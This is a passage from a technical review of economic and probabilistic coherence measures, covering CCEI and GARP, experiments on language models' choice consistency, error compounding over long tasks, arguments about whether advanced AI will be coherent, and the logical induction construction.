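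In another of Echenique's examples, choices alternate between two sets of tastes, and the CCEI rises from 0.42 to 0.50 as the squared distance between their spending shares doubles. The money pump index and Varian's index have the same problem in this case. The example is less convincing, because the two sets of tastes involve spending on entirely different goods from the start, and the distance grows only because spending under each becomes concentrated on a single good.

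Polisson and Quah reply that the CCEI has a clear meaning in terms of cost. If a consumer has a CCEI of 0.9, some well-behaved utility function implies that she never overspent by materially more than 10% for the utility she got, but every such function implies that she overspent by nearly 10% or more at least once. Echenique had already recommended this wording, from an earlier draft of their note, so the two sides largely agree on how to interpret the CCEI.

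In other words, the CCEI is a worst case over purchases, under the utility function that makes that worst case as small as possible. It can't distinguish Alice from Bob because one bad choice is enough to determine the score. The Houtman–Maks index does distinguish them, because only one of Alice's choices has to be dropped to make the rest consistent, compared with five of Bob's. A CCEI near 1 is therefore good evidence that a consumer made no expensive mistake by the standards of some utility function, but a low CCEI is little evidence of how often she makes such mistakes.

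Even perfect cost efficiency allows some surprising behaviour. Polisson and Quah describe a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. She satisfies GARP, although swapping the two purchases would have cut her total spending from 10 to 8. She might want more food during a festival, when prices are high, and the theorem doesn't restrict when she chooses to have more utility.

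### Scores of 1

The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose apples and bananas cost $1 each, and a consumer buys 1 apple and 3 bananas when she could have bought 3 apples and 1 banana for the same $4. Later, apples cost $2 and bananas still cost $1, and she buys 3 apples and 1 banana for $7 when her earlier bundle would have cost $5. These choices violate GARP. But for any e below 1, her first purchase no longer counts as revealing a preference for that bundle over the other, because the two cost the same. So for every e below 1, some utility function explains her choices to within that allowance, but none explains them exactly.

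The money pump index in this example is 2 out of 11, or 18%. If the second bundle had contained slightly more apple, she couldn't have afforded it the first time, the cycle would have vanished, and the index would have dropped to zero. Andrews prefers the CCEI as a training signal because it changes continuously with the agent's choices. Andrews also proves that a suitable test avoids the problem of ties. If the prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions and the agent always spends its whole budget without seeing the other prices, then with probability one the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds.

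A high score also means little if the test is too easy. If only income changes and relative prices stay the same, anyone who spends the whole budget will satisfy GARP, even by choosing at random. To check that a test is hard enough, researchers simulate random choices from the same budgets and see whether they score much lower than the participants' choices. Scores from different experiments also aren't directly comparable, because adding purchases to a data set can lower the CCEI but never raise it. For example, the mean CCEI of 0.870 among Aguiar and Kashaev's participants has to be read in light of their design, which used three assets and 50 budgets.

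Simple rules are an important benchmark too, alongside random choice. An agent that always spends half its money on each of two goods scores exactly 1, because someone whose utility was the product of the two quantities would do the same. The agent can follow this rule, and so be perfectly consistent, without weighing up its options.

### Language models with budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on budget problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. GPT-3.5's choices were more consistent than those of human participants, with average CCEIs above 0.997, but they were sensitive to how the problems were worded. Andrews points out that the problems had only two goods and relatively few budgets.

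Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested four later models. In the risk task, a model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. In the social task, it divided the points between itself and another player. Each model completed 100 runs of 25 budgets each. The table shows mean CCEIs for risk and then social choices.

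| Model | One budget at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

All four models scored higher than simulated random choosers. In comparable experiments, average human scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, but the two small ones became much less consistent when they had to answer everything at once or pick from a list. With probabilities, by contrast, putting related questions into one query removed most of the incoherence. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less opportunity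 to reason step by step. In the standard format, the model could see its earlier choices, so the scores measure consistency within a conversation.

### Irrelevant features of the menu

Other tests look for inconsistencies that budget problems can miss. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both. Cycles were rare. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C at least 95% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so 86% of the time.

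But when both options were the same portfolio, most models almost always chose the same letter. On a scale where 1 means that the two letters are equally likely and 0 means that one is certain, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. This doesn't matter when the options are identical, but it could change the outcome when they are nearly as good as each other. Buchanan and Foster removed the effect from the other tests by averaging over both orders, which a user who asks only once can't do.

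Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two to the other. On this test, where a score of 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single menu, a score of 0.12 means the odds between the original two portfolios changed by a factor of about 15. Part of the difference between Llama and Gemma may reflect how decisive they are, since the same improvement in a portfolio moves Gemma's log-odds almost forty times as far as Llama's. The ranking of the original two portfolios usually stayed the same, so the effect on actual choices is mostly limited to cases where the two were nearly tied.

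Language models that reason before they answer may violate the axioms of expected utility less often. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on the four standard axioms, which include transitivity and the requirement that the agent can compare any two options. Andrews reports that violations were widespread but less common in models that used more reasoning.

The requirement that the agent can compare any two options may be the least realistic of these. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked about their preferences in general terms, the models gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Forcing a choice turns these answers into apparent preferences, and a consistent habit of picking one side could then look like a utility function.

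### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training. A developer could generate any number of budget problems and would need no human labels, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. Aguiar and Kashaev warn that such a penalty could affect training in unexpected ways and that the CCEI is sensitive to the design of the test. A model could also avoid the penalty by splitting every budget equally, much as some of the models that Dragonevskiy trained for coherent probabilities ended up giving uninformative answers.

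Buchanan and Foster instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a particular utility function, expected return minus β times the average squared return, where a higher β means more aversion to risk. They trained one model with a target β of 0.0001 and another with 0.0045, and the models' choices on new menus implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both models scored about 0.99 for treating identical portfolios equally, up from 0.84 before training. But training on a precisely specified utility function didn't improve consistency in every respect. The score for ignoring a worse third option rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in the nearly risk-neutral model but fell to 0.80 in the more risk-averse one.

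To improve predictions of people's choices, Aguiar and Kashaev trained Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, on simulated consumers who satisfied GARP exactly. They then had it predict the purchases of the 154 real participants, most of whom weren't exactly rational. Its error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next purchase and 17–18% lower over longer horizons. Some of the gain may come from learning how budgets limit purchases, but assuming exact rationality evidently helped too.

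### One utility function or many

Afriat's theorem provides a utility function for one set of choices, but that function need not explain another set. Bob's choices in odd and even periods are perfectly consistent when taken separately, but together they score 0.8. A language model could likewise have a CCEI of 1 on grocery budgets and retirement savings separately, while making trade-offs between money now and money later that no single function explains.

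Wang and colleagues found that giving the models a persona, such as an occupation or an age, had no significant effect on their CCEIs. But in a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. Each persona may have its own consistent preferences. Testing this directly would require pooling choices made under different personas. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test. This is sensible if different roles are supposed to have different preferences, but a good score then applies only to that role.

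Different questions can elicit different preferences even without a change of role. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems in which a language model reads a person's description of what they want and judges options for them. These systems often assume a single stable utility function, but their judgments under different prompts are inconsistent with one another.

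Preferences that are consistent across a model's stated choices may also have no influence on its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. A utility scale fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

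The models had room to do better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to some promised outcomes. When success would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no outcome attached. If the models simply hadn't taken the sponsor's promise seriously, the harmful outcomes should have had no effect either. The simplest explanation is that the utility scale describes how these models answer questions about outcomes, and something else determines how hard they work.

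An agent's stated beliefs may be coherent and its choices consistent, yet the choices may not match the beliefs. An agent could state a 50% chance of rain, never accept a Dutch book, and satisfy GARP in every investment, yet consistently invest as if the chance were 90%. In 2015, Echenique and Saito found a condition for checking whether one probability distribution and one concave utility function can together explain a set of investments. Andrews found no study that had applied it to a language model.

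## Whether small inconsistencies add up over many decisions

Small losses over many decisions may leave an agent almost unharmed or almost broke, depending on how much it stakes and whether it repeats its mistakes. Suppose an agent starts with $100 and loses 1% of its stake on every decision. If it stakes $1 each time, it loses a cent per decision and takes 10,000 decisions to lose everything. If it stakes all its money each time, it has about $37 left after 100 decisions and less than half a cent after 1,000. If it instead recognises a losing trade and refuses to repeat it, its total loss is bounded. With 20 flaws that each cost it a cent once, it loses 20 cents however long it goes on.

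An agent with wealth W that loses a fraction ε of a fixed stake s on each decision runs out of money after W/(εs) decisions. If it instead stakes a fraction f of its current wealth each time, it keeps (1 − fε)^T of its money after T decisions, or roughly e^(−fεT), so its losses become serious after about 1/(fε) decisions. An agent that learns, even slowly, can keep its total loss bounded. If it halves ε after each loss, it loses at most εs(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2εs in total on a fixed stake s. But learning requires memory, and a language model that starts every conversation afresh may accept the same losing trade each time.

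Small errors add up more slowly when they are independent and equally likely to gain or lose the agent money. If each error on a $1 bet is one cent, the net gain or loss after 10,000 bets is typically about $1, compared with a loss of $100 if every error is a loss. But the errors may not cancel if a trader sees the agent's price before deciding whether to buy or sell, because the trader can then profit from an error in either direction.

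### Predictions that the agent expects to change

A coherent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have after her next piece of evidence. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, work out how much she can lose if it doesn't. Let D be the largest difference, for any event, between her current probability and that average. (This is half the total variation distance as defined earlier.)

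Suppose that on Friday an agent gives rain on Sunday a probability of 51%, but expects her probability on Saturday to average 50%. That day a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 51 cents that pays $1 if it rains on Sunday. He also pays her 50 cents for a promise to pay him, on Saturday, whatever price she then puts on such a ticket. On Saturday she pays him that amount, and he uses it to buy a rain ticket from her. The two tickets cancel on Sunday, so she loses a cent whether or not it rains.

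Reason and colleagues limit how much of her wealth he can take this way by requiring her always to be able to cover the largest possible payments on what she has sold. If she starts with wealth of 1 and the tickets pay α, she loses αD on Friday and must still have α left to cover her promise. So α can be at most 1/(1 + D), and her sure loss is at most D/(1 + D). No other set of trades at her prices can cause a larger sure loss. A sure loss of L can't exceed D times the range of payoffs from the first day's contracts, and that range is at most 1 − L because she must be able to cover her sales. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

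If D is 0.01, she keeps 1/1.01 of her wealth, and after 100 repetitions, staking as much as she can cover each time, she has about 37% left. But the theorem covers only a single update, and the repeated version needs further assumptions. A gap of the same size must appear before every update, and the bookmaker must know her prices well enough to find it. She must keep staking as much as she can cover, without noticing her losses or earning anything elsewhere. She must also trade at exactly her fair prices. If she charged a third of a cent per dollar of stake on each of the three trades, the bookmaker would earn nothing from this scheme.

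Even if the gap shrinks to zero over time, she keeps a positive share of her wealth in the long run only if the sum of the gaps Dₜ over all rounds t is finite. If the gap is 0.01/t², she keeps about 98% of her wealth forever. With a gap of 0.01/t, her wealth shrinks toward zero, but so slowly that she still has about 87% of it after a million rounds.

Incoherence can also affect decisions when nobody is betting. Reason and colleagues studied models that choose which data to collect next. A standard approach is to pick the data expected to be most informative about some target, which can be measured in several ways. One formula takes the uncertainty in the model's current prediction and subtracts the expected uncertainty after the update. Another, the mutual information, subtracts the same quantity but starts from the uncertainty in the model's average future prediction. A third measures how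 far the prediction is expected to move. All three agree for a coherent model. For a slightly incoherent one, the first differs from the second by an amount proportional to the incoherence, while the third differs from the second by an amount proportional only to the square of the incoherence.

Across 1,000 simulated environments and eight approximate models, the first formula led to a different choice of data from the second in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and its choices were worse on average. The third formula led to a different choice from the second in only 1% to 20% of decisions. With exact Bayesian updating, the formulas always led to the same choice.

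The log loss added by each disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model was, and was uncorrelated with the model's measured incoherence. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the formulas disagreed 80% of the time for the first, adding 0.030 units of log loss per disagreement, and 26% of the time for the second, adding 0.0035. The average added loss per decision was therefore about 26 times higher for the first model.

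In another experiment, an approximate regression model chose 100 data points one at a time. With the first formula, it chose worse data than random selection would have. With the second, the same model did almost as well as exact Bayesian inference. Evidently the approximation was good enough, and the first formula failed because it is correct only for coherent models.

### Updating from incoherent beliefs

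When an agent's probabilities for competing possibilities don't add up to 1, ordinary updating removes this incoherence immediately rather than amplifying it. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and an agent gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed result, then divides by the new total. After heads, the products are 0.54 and 0.05, and dividing by their total, 0.59, gives about 0.92 and 0.08, which are coherent.

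Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, leaves out the division that would make updated beliefs total 1, so that incoherence can be compared before and after an update. Two agents have beliefs about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Agent A's beliefs have density 1/(1 − θ), and agent B's have density 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The total should be 1, but A's is infinite and B's is π, so B is closer to coherence. If the coin lands heads, both densities are multiplied by 1 − θ. A's total becomes exactly 1 and B's becomes π/2, so A is now more coherent. If the coin lands tails, A's total is still infinite and B's is again π/2.

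Babic concludes that degrees of incoherence are a poor guide to who is more rational, since the ranking can depend on a coin toss. This doesn't show that small errors grow, because neither agent's total moves further from 1 and A's error was infinite to begin with. Without the division, an agent's total can move away from 1, as in the two-coin example, where it falls from 1.1 to 0.59. But a perfectly coherent agent who gave each coin a probability of 0.5 would also end up with a total of 0.5, so the updating rule causes the problem. Babic also accepts that less incoherent agents are less vulnerable to Dutch books.

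De Bona and Staffel (2021) prove in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that an incoherent agent can always plan her updates so that her possible sure loss doesn't grow. In their example, Jane and Clara both give a probability of 0.4 to A and B together, 0.4 to B without A, 0.9 to B and 0.1 to not-B. The first two should add up to the third but fall 0.1 short, so a set of bets with stakes no higher than 1 can guarantee each woman a loss of 0.1. If they learn B, Jane plans to give A a probability of 0.5, which keeps her possible sure loss at 0.1, while Clara plans to give it 0.3, which raises hers to 0.23.

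An agent can find the safe plans by taking the coherent probabilities closest to its own, measured by the sum of the gaps, and updating from those in the usual way. In this example, any planned probability for A between 4/9 and 5/9 is safe. An agent who carries out a complete safe plan also ends up coherent.

Errors can also build up within a chain of reasoning, even without new evidence. Dragonevskiy proves a bound for an agent whose probability for each conclusion is at most δ lower than its premises require. If each of n steps uses up to m additional premises, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the agent's doubt about the final conclusion is at most its doubt about the starting claim plus n(mε + δ). Suppose the starting claim is 99% likely, each step adds one premise that is also 99% likely, and δ is half a percentage point. After 20 steps, the doubt could be as high as 31%. The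 bound grows linearly with the number of steps and becomes useless after about 66, when it reaches 100%.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors can grow faster when each one changes the situations the agent meets next. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions, often using only situations the expert encountered. If a system trained this way to drive drifts slightly off the road, it may face views that the expert never saw. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting bound on regret, the learner's shortfall in performance, grows with the square of the task's length.

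Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers and gets every later step wrong, so if its first mistake is at step t of a T-step task, it makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying each of these counts by ε and summing over all the steps gives about εT²/2 expected mistakes, which is within Ross and Bagnell's bound of εT². If ε is one in 10,000, the bound is one mistake in 100 steps but 100 in 1,000. Past 1/ε steps, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the number of steps.

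*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that quadratic growth does occur, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the previous one. A mistake makes the following outputs wrong until another mistake reverses it. By the paper's formula, a 1% error rate leads to an average of about 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100.

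The growth becomes linear if the error rate ε is measured in the situations the learner itself gets into and if mistakes are recoverable. Recoverable means that if the expert took over after one wrong action, the total extra cost would be at most some constant u. The extra cost over T steps is then at most uTε. In the proof, the expert starts in control of every step, and the learner takes over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step. For a driver who can steer back into the lane, u is small, but on a cliff road it may be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the bound quadratic again.

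Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, addresses the first condition. The learner acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation that came up, and the learner trains again with those answers added to its data. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and Super Mario Bros., but it can't make an irreversible mistake reversible.

Language models learn partly by imitation, since they are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports an earlier result that this training can keep errors from amplifying at all if some model in the class being trained exactly matches the source of the data. The training uses log loss, which is based on the probability the model gives each correct token. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the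 log probability of the whole text, so a low total loss means the model fits the whole sequence well.

But this guarantee itself assumes that some model in the class matches the data perfectly, and it can fail when none does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* shows that amplification is still avoidable in principle, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only so far. For a trained system, the error that matters may therefore include the distance between the data and the best available model, which more data of the same kind won't remove.

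### Language models on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts with a model that, like the button-pressing machine described earlier, gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5/ln p steps without error, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. So raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

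Real language models don't fit these assumptions. The same paper reports that their accuracy per step isn't constant over long tasks and that they may correct their own mistakes, and both can change the outcome a lot. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per step of going wrong and, once it has, a 20% chance per step of noticing and fixing the problem. At the end of a 1,000-step task, it has about a 95% chance of being on track, compared with one in 23,000 if it never corrects anything. Correction is possible for a bug in a program but not for a deleted file with no backup.

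Correlated errors can also let a model complete more long tasks than we would expect from its average error rate. Suppose a model gets every step right on nine tasks out of ten but only 90% of steps right on the tenth. Its average accuracy is 99%, and it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks without error. If the same errors were spread independently over all the tasks, it would complete only 37%. We therefore can't predict much about long tasks from average accuracy per step unless we also know how errors cluster and how often the model recovers.

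*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, where the model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance, where it picks inconsistently among the options. It defines error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. This differs from coherence in de Finetti's sense, because a model that is wrong in the same way every time has an error-incoherence of zero. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as models grew larger.

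Such a shift would make failures easier to reduce in some settings. If a model's answers vary but are usually right, running it several times and taking the most common answer will remove many of its mistakes, but this doesn't help with a consistent bias. Random errors also partly cancel when their effects add up, as in the $1 bets above. Neither advantage applies when one bad action is enough to ruin the task.

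### Will advanced AI be coherent?

Some researchers have argued that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs the argument as follows. If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a certain loss. Developers and competition will make advanced systems highly competent, and competent systems won't be exploitable in this way, so their preferences will satisfy the axioms.

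By this argument, we should expect an inconsistency to be fixed only when it loses more money than the fix would cost. If an agent makes n decisions a week with an average stake of s, meets a capable exploiter with probability q on each one, and loses a fraction ε of the stake when exploited, its expected weekly loss is nqsε. A trading system that makes a million $1,000 trades a day and loses 0.01% on each one loses $100,000 a day, so its owner has good reason to fix it. A shopping assistant that makes ten $50 purchases a week, with a 1% flaw that one seller in a hundred can exploit, loses an average of five cents a week, so the flaw may never be worth fixing.

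The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose work Bales cites, rejects the first step for completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Oslo and one in Lima, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't create one. The agent isn't indifferent, because if it were, it would prefer whichever job came with the extra dollar. It could swap the Oslo job with the extra dollar for the Lima job, then swap that for the Oslo job without the dollar, and end up a dollar worse off. But it can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices, this policy protects it without ever requiring it to act against a preference.

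An agent with incomplete preferences can have zero exploitability without maximising any utility function. If betting odds expose an agent to only a small sure loss, they must be nearly coherent, but when preferences are incomplete, even an absence of losses doesn't guarantee near-coherence. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour, but points out that nobody has shown that violating the continuity axiom leads to a certain loss. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of some terrible outcome, which is strange but isn't a guaranteed loss.

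Bales's other objection is that exploitation usually needs an exploiter who knows about the flaw and is willing and able to use it. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet they survive in competitive markets. Coherence doesn't protect an agent against lies, threats or better-informed traders, so improving its knowledge of the stock market might be a better use of effort than perfecting its preferences. Full coherence may also take too much computation. Bales therefore defends only a weaker claim, that competition will push AI systems closer to unexploitable behaviour, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk.

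Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended a pressure of this kind against a different objection. Rohin Shah had argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence alone seems to rule nothing out. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it actually cares about gym access and money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant, its makers and its competitors all have some reason to replace that behaviour with something more consistent.

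Ordinary offers in the wrong order are enough to cause this waste, even without a hostile trader. The regression model that chose its data badly had no opponent either. Bales's objection therefore limits the pressure toward coherence but doesn't remove it, and neither side has measured how strong that pressure is. Grace points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that the pressure can be weak. Grace also points out that designed systems have sometimes achieved quickly what took evolution that long.

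## Reasoners that no efficient trader can exploit

The earlier sections put no limit on how much mathematics a bookmaker could know. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is odd. A bookmaker who has computed the digit knows whether to buy or sell, and makes a sure 50 cents on a ticket that pays $1. The only coherent probabilities for a claim that mathematics settles are 0 and 1, so the agent is 0.5 away from coherence. By that measure, being unsure of the result of a calculation is a worse error than the least coherent language model made on an average day of stock forecasts.

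The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that de Finetti's standard requires logical omniscience, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent by knowing a single logical fact that the agent doesn't. Ian Hacking had suggested in 1967 that if A implies B, an agent need not give B at least as much probability as A until it has proved the implication. But his proposal doesn't specify what the agent should believe before it finds the proof.

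Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker test. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) supplies one by restricting the bookmaker, here called a trader, rather than the loss. An agent passes if no trader who works in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make an unlimited profit from it. Polynomial time means that the work for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader may still win a million dollars from an agent that passes, as long as her total winnings never exceed some finite limit.

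### The market and its traders

The agent expresses its beliefs as market prices. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

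A trader sees the prices and decides how many shares to buy or sell. Each day, her net worth is calculated under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far allow. She exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and she buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, she can't have lost more than the $5 she has spent by then, and she gains 50 cents every day afterward.

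She can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is, and shares of A cost 20 cents while shares of B cost 30 cents. She can buy ten of each for $5, and together they must be worth at least $10. A market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one from three parts. The first, MarketMaker, sets prices against a single trader. It uses a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. The trades must depend continuously on the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences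 that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't profit whatever turns out to be true. A computer can search through fractions until it finds prices so close to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below $1.

The second part, Budgeter, scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars, and leaves them unchanged if the trader would have stayed within that budget anyway. The third part, TradingFirm, combines all polynomial-time traders into one. It lists every program with every polynomial time limit, cuts off any program that exceeds its limit, and gives the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If any trader on the list makes unlimited profits, the firm makes a fixed fraction of them, so its profits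 are unlimited too.

The inductor runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm. TradingFirm always earns less than $1 in total, so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

### What the prices come to reflect

Many properties of good reasoning follow from this condition, because a trader could profit if any of them failed. For example, each sentence's price converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also fully coherent. The prices of theorems approach 1, those of contradictions approach 0, and those of sentences that the axioms can't settle converge to values strictly in between.

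A logical inductor recognises patterns before the proofs arrive. This is more useful than eventually becoming certain of every theorem, which an agent could easily do by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when the proof arrives. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general, so the only way to check its nth output is to run it. From some day on, the inductor is nearly certain on day n that the nth output is one of the three, even if the run will take another billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

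The inductor's probabilities also reflect logical relations between claims that it can't yet decide. Its probabilities for the outputs 0, 1 and 2 approach a total of 1 even while it can't tell which is right. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, its probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

### Sentences about the prices themselves

Some sentences describe the inductor's own beliefs. Suppose the sentence L is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A share of L is then worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader who buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price.

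The continuity requirement rules this trader out. She can buy a full share at 49 cents, buy half a share at 49.5 cents and sell half a share at 50.5 cents, but then she must trade nothing at exactly 50 cents. For a daily series of such sentences, the inductor's price converges to 50 cents. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price converges to 80 cents and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of the threshold it will fall on. Kato used the same device to make the bound on miscalibration continuous.

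Continuity limits how precisely the inductor can know its own probabilities. It learns whether its current probability for a claim lies between two bounds, unless that probability is very close to either bound. The margin in which it may be wrong shrinks to zero over time.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. Its current probability for a claim approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give the claim later. A bookmaker could profit from the rain forecaster because the forecaster violated this condition. A stronger result resembles the reflection principle. On the supposition that it will later give a claim more than 95%, the inductor now gives the claim at least about 95%, even if it currently finds the claim unlikely.

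Self-trust needs an exception for paradoxical sentences. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the inductor's probability for it next year is below 0.5. If that probability is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor's current probability for the sentence, conditional on this, is rightly close to zero. The self-trust theorem allows for such cases by using a gradual threshold for the later probability instead of a sharp one.

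The inductor's confidence that its own axioms are consistent is similarly limited. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor is nearly certain on every sufficiently late day n that no proof of a contradiction from those axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols. But its probability that no such proof of any length exists stays below 1, even in the limit.

### No guarantee for any particular day

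None of these results implies anything about the inductor's beliefs on a given day. A market is still a logical inductor if someone sets every price to zero on day 23, or changes prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days. An agent that will run for only a thousand days could therefore have absurd beliefs throughout and still match the first thousand days of some logical inductor.

No program can calculate how long we would have to wait, either. Suppose a program gave, for every theorem and every ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable in arithmetic, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and meanwhile check, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price is ever at or below 1 − ε after the calculated day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something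 below 1, so the check finds such a price.

The construction does imply a limit on each trader's winnings. The firm earns less than $1, its other traders can lose at most $2 between them, and it copies the kth trader with a weight of 2^(−k−b). So from the day the firm begins to copy her, the kth trader wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If she is hundredth on the list and always risks less than $10, the limit is about 4 × 10³³ dollars. If the same trader were first on the list, it would be about $6,000, so the limit depends on an arbitrary ordering of programs.

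The construction is far too slow to run in practice. Each day MarketMaker tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values, and 100 independent sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method of ideal prediction, whose basic idea of weighting many simple experts by their success has been useful in practical systems. For a practical version, they suggest trying a narrow subject, very simple traders and approximate prices, but leave open whether that would work.

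Even in the limit, the protection covers only traders in the chosen class. Suppose the digits of π are unpredictable in polynomial time, and the inductor prices "the nth digit is a 7" at 10 cents. A trader with enough computing power to find each digit before trading can buy a share when the claim is true, gaining 90 cents, and sell one when it is false, gaining 10. If she trades one share a day, she makes an average of 18 cents a day for as long as she keeps trading.

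### Applying the test to decisions

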